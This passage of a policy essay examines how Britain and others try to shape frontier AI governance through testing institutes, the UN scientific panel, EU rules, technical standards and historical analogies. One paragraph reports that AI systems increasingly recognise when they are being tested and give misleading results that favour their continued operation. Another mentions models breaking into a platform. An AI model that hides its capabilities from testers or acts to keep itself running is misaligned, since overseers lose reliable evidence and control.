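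An outside tester can also compare different companies' unreleased models, which no developer can easily do. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier, easier range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and the institute inferred that gains in cyber capability were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A government would react differently to an industry-wide trend than to one company's breakthrough. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

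None of these findings is a rule. Anthropic fixed a weakness, but it did not accept a general requirement that safeguards withstand, for example, ten hours of expert attack before a release. Testing produces norms only if other people adopt the tester's methods. The institute has had some success with Inspect, a free software framework for evaluating models, which it released in May 2024. METR, the American evaluator, has since moved its tests to Inspect. Anyone who uses the framework adopts some British decisions about how to run and record a test, but not about how much risk is acceptable.

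### The international network of institutes

Governments have tried to agree on methods through a network of testing institutes. They announced the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and launched the network in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although most of the world's frontier developers are in China and the United States.

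The members have run three joint exercises and have learned mainly that comparable results are hard to get. In 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages. Singapore then led an exercise that tested two open models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers used AI models to grade the answers and checked the grades against those of human reviewers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grading both varied with the language and the type of harm. A government that tested only in English, with an automated grader, could therefore approve a model that was less safe in the languages most of its citizens use.

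A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants focused on methodological problems and did not try to rank the models. That was sensible for a new kind of test, but it did not produce a pass mark that regulators could use.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* calls the change a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who described the network's mission as trust. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global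 AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, note that the British institute had dropped "safety" from its name that February, and the American one in June. The network's new purpose is narrower and more technical, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to remain members.

The network produced its first guidance on best practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Britain coordinates the network, but the guidance builds on a publication from NIST, the American standards agency. A coordinator can propose what to work on next (the members have chosen AI agents), but it can't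 direct another country's institute.

The Canadian institute raised a problem for all evaluators: how much to disclose. Scientists normally earn trust by publishing enough for others to repeat their work. But publishing every detail of a dangerous capability might help criminals, and a developer could train its next model to pass the published test. The institute favours as much transparency as possible, with sensitive datasets and methods held back. Outsiders then have to take part of the result on trust, which makes a country's reputation for honest testing more valuable.

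### Two scientific assessments

Most governments will never run their own tests of frontier AI models, and they learn about the science from reports that summarise it. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned, now competes for their attention with the UN panel's preliminary report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the British-backed report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

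| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Experts | More than 100 contributors to the 2026 edition | 40 members from 37 countries |
| Role of governments | More than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members from the secretary-general's list |
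| Final say on content | The chair and writers | The members, by broad consensus |
| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute | UN digital office, with staff from other agencies |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* before the Seoul summit and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute organises the work, which gives Britain a continuing part in defining the problem, although the writers control the content. But the American government declined to endorse the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*, and each summit's host decides how much attention the report gets.

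The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and no nationality has more than two seats. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members then wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, Ressa said at the United Nations launch on 1 July. A full report is due in 2027. The panel cites the British-backed report as evidence of AI's continuing progress, so some of the work that began at Bletchley has reached 193 governments.

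At the launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's job, and that if it did so, "our work would become very politicized". Ressa argued that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. She described its findings as the minimum that all 40 members accepted. The members came close to making a recommendation once, when they called a UN-based platform for talks with developers "one promising option".

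This restraint protects the panel's standing, but a government can accept every finding and still not know what to do about a model that fails a test. The UN assigned that decision to the Global Dialogue, which has no power to regulate.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the main criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They object that outsiders have no means of checking for bias, though they do not accuse anyone of it.

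The UN's independent panel on AI names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it has published no declarations of members' interests. Some members work for AI developers. Joëlle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a researcher at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, though it would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group.

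Governments could also put pressure on the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia when the General Assembly appointed the members. Tucker and colleagues also ask whether states can filter the findings, as they do with the climate panel's summaries by approving them line by line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the founding resolution did not define how the panel would decide its rules of procedure.

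The remaining objections concern the science. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but its report presents a broad consensus and gives little detail about who disagreed or why. The panel warns that developers assess their own products, but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. It emphasizes catastrophic risk without explaining how it chose its priorities, and Tucker and colleagues note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members.

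The UN's explanation of the panel, which predates this criticism, answers part of it. The United Nations says the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", which largely addresses the fear that states would edit them line by line. It also says members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but this does not meet the objection because the UN does not promise to publish the disclosures. Publishing them and the donors' contributions would be cheap, and there seems to be no good reason to wait until 2027.

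Reliance on developers' evidence is harder to end. The panel has no laboratory, so it can only summarise what others publish. Governments that want an assessment independent of companies' own figures need public institutes to do the tests, and few such institutes exist.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain has exported expert advice successfully before. In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the new techniques. Its 1984 report recommended letting scientists study human embryos under licence, but making it a crime to keep one alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A band of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that time, after which an embryo normally can no longer split into twins.

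An American ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, but the US government never acted on its report. Britain put the same limit into law in 1990 and set up a regulator to license laboratories. Other governments could then copy a working system. By 2016 at least twelve countries, including Canada, Australia and Sweden, had the limit in law, according to a count by Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston in *Nature*. China and India had put it in guidelines.

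The rule spread partly because it was easy to apply, since an inspector only has to count days. It also allowed people with different views of the embryo to compromise. Three of the sixteen members of Warnock's committee opposed all embryo research, and many scientists wanted more freedom, but the majority could defend a fixed limit to both groups. For three decades the limit barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for that long.

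That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then ended the experiments to respect the limit. The New York team's decision is about as clear as evidence of a norm's influence gets, because no federal law required the team to end an experiment it could have continued.

Countries that rejected the rule's premise never adopted it. Germany bans research that destroys embryos, and the US Congress withholds federal money from such research but sets no national limit for private laboratories. The rule also came under pressure once it began to hold back research. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped listing longer experiments as forbidden, and in 2024 Britain's own regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

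An AI capability is harder to measure than a number of days, because the test result depends on the prompts, tools and time the model gets. The institute treats the Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate. A limit on dangerous capabilities would also cost developers money from the start. An AI threshold would therefore probably need a law behind it sooner than the 14-day limit did.

### The Tallinn Manual

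Estonia became a centre of expertise on the law of cyber conflict even though it had no comparable law of its own for other countries to adopt. After cyberattacks disrupted its government, banks and newspapers in 2007, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre opened in Tallinn. The centre invited a group of experts, led by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Their *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, contained 95 rules, mostly about war and the use of force. The second edition, published in 2017, contained 154 rules and also covered peacetime. The manual gives the experts' own views and is not legally binding on any country, including Estonia.

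The manual spread because legal advisers in ministries and armed forces had to decide whether an operation was lawful, with hardly any treaties or court rulings on the subject. It gave them a numbered rule for most questions and a commentary that recorded where the experts had disagreed. More than 50 states also discussed drafts of the second edition at meetings that the Dutch government organised in The Hague. Governments have since begun to publish their own positions, and some, including Germany's in 2021, cite the manual.

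States were much less willing to let the manual limit their conduct. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Efrony and Shany examined eleven cyber operations and found that the states involved seldom relied on the manual's rules. Victim states often preferred to stay silent or vague about the law, which kept their options open. In 2018, Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected one of the manual's central positions when he said he saw no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. Russia and China favoured new agreements negotiated by states over a text that experts had written for a NATO-affiliated centre.

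Estonia's control over the text was limited too. In 2019 its president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that states could take countermeasures on behalf of an ally hit by a cyberattack, which most of the manual's experts had doubted. Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, gained a reputation and a place in serious discussions of the subject. But the manual influenced how lawyers argue much more than what intelligence agencies do.

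### Access that companies can withdraw

The main weakness in Britain's position is that AI testers often need permission from the developers they hope to influence. A developer can decline to share a model, share it late or limit what testers may examine. Warnock's committee and the Tallinn experts could do their work without such permission.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told *Time* that it had given the model to the British institute only after the public release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google suffered some embarrassment but no penalty. Even when a developer cooperates, it sets the timetable. The institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, which is enough time for automated tests but short for working out why a model behaves as it does.

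A developer's home government can also interrupt access. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 an American export-control directive made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. American rules on access to unreleased models could therefore matter more to the institute than any company's goodwill.

However, access has deepened over three years without a law. In 2024 the institute struggled to see most models before release, but in 2026 OpenAI gave it one with the cyber safeguards turned off and let it publish an alarming result. A company that withdrew now would lose free expertise and give its critics an argument for compulsory testing. Even then, Britain would keep Inspect and the experience of its staff. Testers can also examine open-weight models without permission, because developers cannot recall the weights once they are public.

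Under the voluntary arrangement, an institute that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did. There is no public evidence that the British institute has done so. The Zero Energy report was fairly critical, but it agreed with the developer's own rating. A harder test of the institute's independence would be a finding, just before a valuable launch, that a company had rated its model too low.

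Parliament could give the institute a right to examine models before their sale in Britain, but testers with full legal access could still reach the wrong conclusions. The United Nations panel warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Because of this, trustworthy results would also require better science.

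## Rules that spread through markets and technical standards

A government that controls access to a large market can make a safety rule a condition of sale, and the rule may then spread abroad through the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She wanted to explain how European rules on subjects such as privacy, competition and the environment had changed business far beyond Europe, although no other government had agreed to them.

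### Bradford's five conditions

A jurisdiction gets this effect only if it meets five conditions, Bradford (2021) says in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her theory. It needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, and companies must have good reason not to make a separate product for each market.

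The EU meets the condition on market size. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimates its share of the world AI market at about 20% based on spending data, 22% based on Europe's share of the software market, and 15% based on its share of world economic output. Whether rules spread also depends on the structure of the industry. The EU's rules on chemicals spread because large multinationals sell chemicals worldwide, but its rules on metals did not, because most metal firms sell close to home. Frontier AI is more like chemicals, since a few companies sell the same models almost everywhere.

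Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and order a company to correct a fault. But the office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's institute, which has no such powers, had more than 100 technical staff a year earlier.

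The office also depends on companies for information. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament responsible for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

The EU led on strictness. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training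 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Some American states have since passed frontier AI laws, narrowing the EU's lead.

The fourth condition concerns elasticity, or how much buyers and sellers change their behaviour when a rule raises costs. Bradford contrasts consumers with capital. Investors can move money out of Europe to avoid a financial rule, but consumers will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, so a company that wants to sell to people in France has to follow the rules that apply there.

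Companies can still delay or withhold products in the EU. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and launched it there two months later. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American release. In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its new image-reading Llama models from people and companies based in the EU. The companies mostly blamed privacy law, competition law or general uncertainty, so these cases are weak evidence about the AI Act itself. They do show that a developer can give up less by launching late than by leaving, and let European users complain to their governments in the meantime.

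### Which duties a developer can confine to Europe

Bradford thinks the fifth condition, non-divisibility, explains the most. Sometimes a company can't legally divide its conduct by country, as with a global merger, which can't go ahead in only some countries. In other cases the technology can't be separated, or a second version would cost more than it saved.

Siegmann and Anderljung ask how early in development a company would have to "fork" its product into one version that complies with a rule and another for other markets. Tesla complied with a European rule on driver assistance by reducing what its software could do in Europe, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. That fork came late in development and cost little. A rule about training data forces a fork before training, the most expensive step, so a developer would have to train a second model.

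Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement over whether EU rules for frontier AI would spread to other markets. One view is that AI rules are easier to confine to one market than data protection rules. Data protection rules made firms rebuild the systems that store and process data, and it then made little sense to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep one model and just give European customers more paperwork. The opposing view is that the safety measures the EU expects apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would cost too much.

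Both views can be right, because the duties apply at different stages. The table applies Siegmann and Anderljung's test to five of them.

| Duty in Europe | What it would take to confine it to Europe | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to a machine | A different screen for European users | Small, unless users elsewhere come to expect it |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Impossible, since anyone can read it | Worldwide |
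| Leave certain works out of the training data | A second training run | Worldwide, if the developer sells one model |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | A separate model, since the results describe the model wherever people use it | Worldwide |
| Block dangerous answers | A filter that depends on the user's location | The developer's choice |

The last duty matters a great deal for safety, and a developer could easily confine it to Europe technically. But the developer would gain little by giving Americans instructions for a weapon that it refused to give Europeans, and would risk a scandal and lawsuits at home.

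### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing doesn't exempt a company from the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way, according to TechInformed.

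The European Commission lists 21 companies that accept the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed found no Chinese company among the early signatories.

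Most leading American developers accepted the code, but several had published safety frameworks before it existed. To show a Brussels effect, a researcher would need to find a change these developers made outside Europe because of the code. Siegmann and Anderljung cite that kind of evidence for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One study found that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to erase their data and the right to move it to another service, although no American federal law required either.

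The EU has meanwhile postponed another part of the Act, which covers high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to control a medical device. In June 2026 the Parliament approved a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for systems inside products such as toys and lifts will apply from August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement carried by the EU's diplomatic service.

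The European Commission said the delay would help ensure that technical standards were ready before the duties applied. But Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time.

The delay affects the products for which Siegmann and Anderljung most expected rules to spread, such as medical devices and systems for managing workers, but it leaves the duties on frontier models in place. The same package also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The EU's position on frontier AI is therefore stronger than the delay suggests, but companies have now seen that the EU can postpone its deadlines.

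### Comply, leave or build a second version

Siegmann and Anderljung describe two decisions that a developer makes when facing a new rule. The developer first decides whether the market is still worth serving, and then whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or only where the law requires it. The size of the market affects both decisions.

Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $10 billion and keeps half of it as profit before the cost of any new rule. A government then introduces a safety rule that costs $100 million a year to meet, however many customers the developer has there. Building and maintaining a separate version for that market costs another $200 million. Applying the rule everywhere avoids this cost, but makes the product slower and slightly less attractive, and loses the developer 1% of its revenue in other markets. (For simplicity, all of that lost revenue is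 lost profit.)

| Yearly result, in millions of dollars | Market worth 20% of revenue | Market worth 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the market | 0 | 0 |
| Build a separate version | 1,000 − 100 − 200 = 700 | 150 − 100 − 200 = −150 |
| Follow the rule everywhere | 1,000 − 100 − 80 = 820 | 150 − 100 − 97 = −47 |

In the larger market, the developer follows the rule everywhere, so the whole world gets the safer product. In the smaller market, it leaves because both ways of staying lose money. With these costs, worldwide compliance is better than leaving only if the market supplies more than about 3.9% of the developer's revenue.

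Market size mainly affects whether the developer stays in a country. If it stays, it will make a single version for all markets only if a separate version costs more than applying the rule abroad. Here a separate version costs $200 million, while applying the rule abroad costs $80 million or $97 million. If a separate version cost only $20 million, perhaps because the developer could comply by adding a filter, it would make a different version for each market. The smaller country would then keep the product and protect its own citizens, but its rule would have no effect elsewhere.

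A middle-sized country seldom gets a Brussels effect alone, because a developer can leave its market and keep most of its sales. Britain produces roughly 3% of world economic output and South Korea less than 2%. A large penalty doesn't solve the problem. If a developer with $10 billion in annual worldwide sales made 3% of them in a country that copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide sales, the country could demand $300 million. That is everything the developer earns there in a year, so the threat would make leaving more attractive.

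Middle-sized countries can do better by adopting the same rule, so that the developer pays the fixed cost only once. In the example, two countries with 3% each would make worldwide compliance profitable, at 300 − 100 − 94 = $106 million. Alternatively, countries can choose duties that are cheap to meet. If the rule cost $30 million instead of $100 million, one country with 3% would be enough, though the developer would gain only $23 million by staying.

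Italy is only an apparent exception, because it was enforcing the EU's GDPR when it acted against OpenAI. Its data protection authority made the company suspend ChatGPT there in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service a month later with better privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI had to expect other European authorities to make the same demands, so its access to the whole EU market was at stake.

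### Britain and South Korea

Britain has tried to be the home of AI regulation without a statute on frontier AI. In the July 2024 King's Speech, the new Labour government promised to seek suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026 no such law existed, and the government was still putting international agreement first. Britain therefore has no rule on frontier models that could spread through a Brussels effect, however attractive its market.

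South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it places extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as health care and loans. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country.

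The maximum administrative fine is tiny by comparison, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Frontier developers may still comply to keep good relations with the Korean government and Korea's large technology firms, but the law gives them little financial reason to change the models they offer in other countries.

South Korea's law starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as California's law on frontier models, according to Schwab and colleagues. A developer can therefore reuse much of the same assessment, which reduces the cost of compliance and makes the Korean law easier to enforce. The overlap also makes it harder to attribute any change in what the developer does to South Korea.

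So far, Britain probably has more influence than South Korea on frontier developers, because its institute has found faults that companies then repaired, but South Korea has the stronger legal position if a company stops cooperating. The two approaches are compatible. A British law requiring developers to let the institute test their models would cost them little to obey, and they could not confine its benefits to Britain, because the institute would test the same models that everyone else uses.

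### Who writes a technical standard

A country too small to set terms through its market can still help write the standards that larger markets use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, set up the main international committee for AI standards, SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute holds the committee's secretariat, which organises meetings, circulates drafts and keeps the work on schedule, and is supposed to do so neutrally. Switzerland gets no additional vote for hosting the headquarters of both parent organisations.

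Each country joins through one national standards body, such as BSI in Britain. A member proposes a project, which goes ahead only if enough countries support it and offer experts. Those experts, many of whom work for companies, write a draft and revise it in response to comments from the national bodies. The draft then goes to a formal vote. The process often takes about three years.

To pass the main vote, a standard needs approval from at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. National bodies outside the committee can also vote, and abstentions don't count. If 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote, the standard passes with up to 10 objections and fails with 11. The United States, China and Ireland have one vote each, so neither of the leading AI powers can block a standard alone.

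SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. But the standard does not set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop, so a certified company can release a model that is very good at cyberattacks.

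In Europe, the equivalent committee is JTC 21, which belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Danish Standards holds its secretariat, so a country of six million people administers the committee writing the detailed standards for the AI Act. To pass, a standard needs approval from at least 55% of the national members that vote, representing at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population.

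Britain and Switzerland belong to CEN and CENELEC, so they can send experts to JTC 21 to help write the standards for the EU's AI Act. But since 2022, EU law has reserved the final decision on standards requested by the Commission to the national standards bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries, so neither country can vote on whether to adopt them.

JTC 21 has also been slow. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. This gave the EU its main practical reason for the Omnibus delay. JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard is designed to help organisations manage their own risks, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights.

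### How a voluntary standard becomes obligatory

*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most direct route is a law that cites the standard. The EU uses a milder method. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company may choose another method, but it then has to prove that the method works, so most firms prefer the presumption.

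Standards bodies have an opportunity to shape the rules for frontier AI. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. Whoever writes that standard could replace a code negotiated over many months with their own definitions and tests.

Governments can spread a standard through procurement, without legislation. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers for certain contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic computer security. A supplier that refuses to get one loses the contract. Large companies make similar demands of their own suppliers, so a standard can spread down a supply chain to firms that don't know who wrote it.

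Trade law also pushes governments towards international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their product rules on relevant ones, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002, Peru won a case under this provision against the EU, which let only one species of fish be sold as "sardines" although an international food standard allowed other species under qualified names. Similarly, a country that wrote its own safety rules for AI-controlled machinery might have to explain why it had ignored a standard from SC 42. However, the agreement covers goods, so it applies much less clearly to a model that people use over the internet.

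In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies on both sides of the Atlantic and found that European firms had more influence than American firms over ISO and IEC product standards. Market power does not explain this result, because it should usually favour the United States. In most European countries, a single national body gathers the views of industry early and presents them as a single position. In the United States, hundreds of standards organisations compete, and many firms learned of an international proposal too late to change it.

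Büthe and Mattli also tested this explanation on accounting, where the United States had one dominant standard-setter and Europe's system was fragmented. The Americans had more influence over international accounting rules. Wealth and market size do not easily explain why the same country did well in accounting and badly in the other field.

Büthe and Mattli's findings are encouraging for a middle power, since a good national standards body, which Britain and South Korea both have, is far easier to build than a large market. But they studied fields in which one international organisation clearly dominated, and frontier AI doesn't have such an organisation yet. Developers, METR and government institutes all publish methods for testing models, and they revise them several times in the three years that an ISO standard can take. The new international standards that Burnham has promised from the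 AI Security Institute therefore wouldn't bind anyone until a committee, a legislature or a large buyer adopted them.

### The Basel Committee and bank capital

Bank capital rules show how a small group of regulators can write a standard that most of the world adopts. The central banks of the leading industrial economies created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses abroad. The committee meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland, and its decisions have no legal force.

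A bank's capital, the money it has from shareholders and a few similar sources, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the early 1980s many banks held little capital, and the Latin American debt crisis of 1982 showed how dangerous that was. But a regulator that acted alone in raising capital requirements would put its own banks at a disadvantage, and American banks complained particularly about Japanese rivals that operated with much less capital.

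The committee discussed common rules for years without agreeing. In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal. They supervised New York and London, the two financial centres that no large international bank could avoid, so other countries had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet Anglo-American terms in both cities. Japan joined the talks and reached an understanding with the United States and Britain that year. The whole committee published a proposal in December 1987 and its final accord in July 1988.

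The 1988 Basel Accord required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk, by the end of 1992. An ordinary company loan counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and a bond from the government of a rich country at zero. A bank with $100 million of each therefore needed 8% of $150 million, or $12 million. A supervisor in any country could apply this formula with a list of the bank's assets.

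The committee had members from only twelve countries, but more than 100 eventually adopted some version of the rules. Average capital at large banks in the main member countries also rose, from 9.3% of risk-adjusted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Banks were also under market pressure to become stronger in those years, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the accord.

Scholars disagree about why the accord succeeded. Ethan Kapstein emphasised British and American leadership and a problem that regulators shared. They all wanted safer banks, but none wanted to act first. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians wanted to impose costs on foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. The order of events favours an explanation based on market power, because years of discussion had produced little, but the accord followed within 18 months of the bilateral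 deal. Still, the other members were not simply coerced. Japan, for example, won the right for its banks to count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, which made the rule much easier for them to meet.

Power over New York and London explains less about the many countries that adopted the rules later, since some had hardly any banks in either city. They adopted the rules partly because foreign lenders and rating agencies treated the 8% ratio as a sign of a sound bank, and because from the late 1990s the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assessed countries' banking supervision against the committee's principles. Copying an existing formula was also easier than inventing one. Some governments adopted the ratio on paper but let weak banks overstate their capital, so the rules had less effect than the number of adopters suggests.

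Switzerland's part in this was small. The Bank for International Settlements had been in Basel since 1930, because the founding governments wanted a neutral country and the city had good railway connections. Swiss officials sat on the committee as one of twelve delegations. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England chaired it from 1977 to 1988, and bankers often called it the Cooke Committee. Foreign banks would still have needed access to New York and London if the committee had met in Vienna or Brussels.

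Britain could lead in 1987 because it controlled something that foreign companies needed and could not get elsewhere. It controls nothing like that in frontier AI, where American developers could lose the British market and still have access to about 97% of the world economy. For a rule on frontier models to work, Britain would need a partner with a much larger market, as the Bank of England did when it made its agreement with the Americans.

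## How voluntary commitments become binding

The Basel Accord was voluntary until national regulators wrote it into their own rules. Nearly everything AI diplomacy has produced since 2023 is still voluntary, so the value of a hub depends partly on whether and when voluntary commitments become binding.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how legalized an agreement is on three scales. Obligation means that a state has a legal duty, so a state harmed by a breach can make a legal claim. Precision means that the text clearly states what the duty requires. Delegation means that the parties have authorised a court, agency or other third party to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes.

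An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone except the states themselves. The table shows how Abbott and colleagues rate four older agreements and applies the same scales to two texts on AI.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
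|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | High, for states that ratify, once in force | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
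| Bletchley Declaration on AI, 2023 | Low | Low | Low |

The Bletchley Declaration ranks lowest on all three. It creates no legal duty, and no court or agency interprets it. As Natorski shows, its language balances "enormous global opportunities" against "significant risks", which gives a ministry no standard for checking its own conduct. The Council of Europe's convention does create duties, but in general terms. For example, it requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, and each government decides what is adequate.

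A vague rule can still be strong if someone has the authority to interpret it. America's main antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" but barely defines them, and the courts have turned it into a detailed body of law. Most international agreements have no such court, so the states that a vague rule is supposed to restrain decide for themselves what it means.

Precision doesn't always make a rule stricter either. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40, but a speed limit of 55 won't slow them down. A numerical threshold for frontier models could fail in the same way if governments set it above anything developers plan to do.

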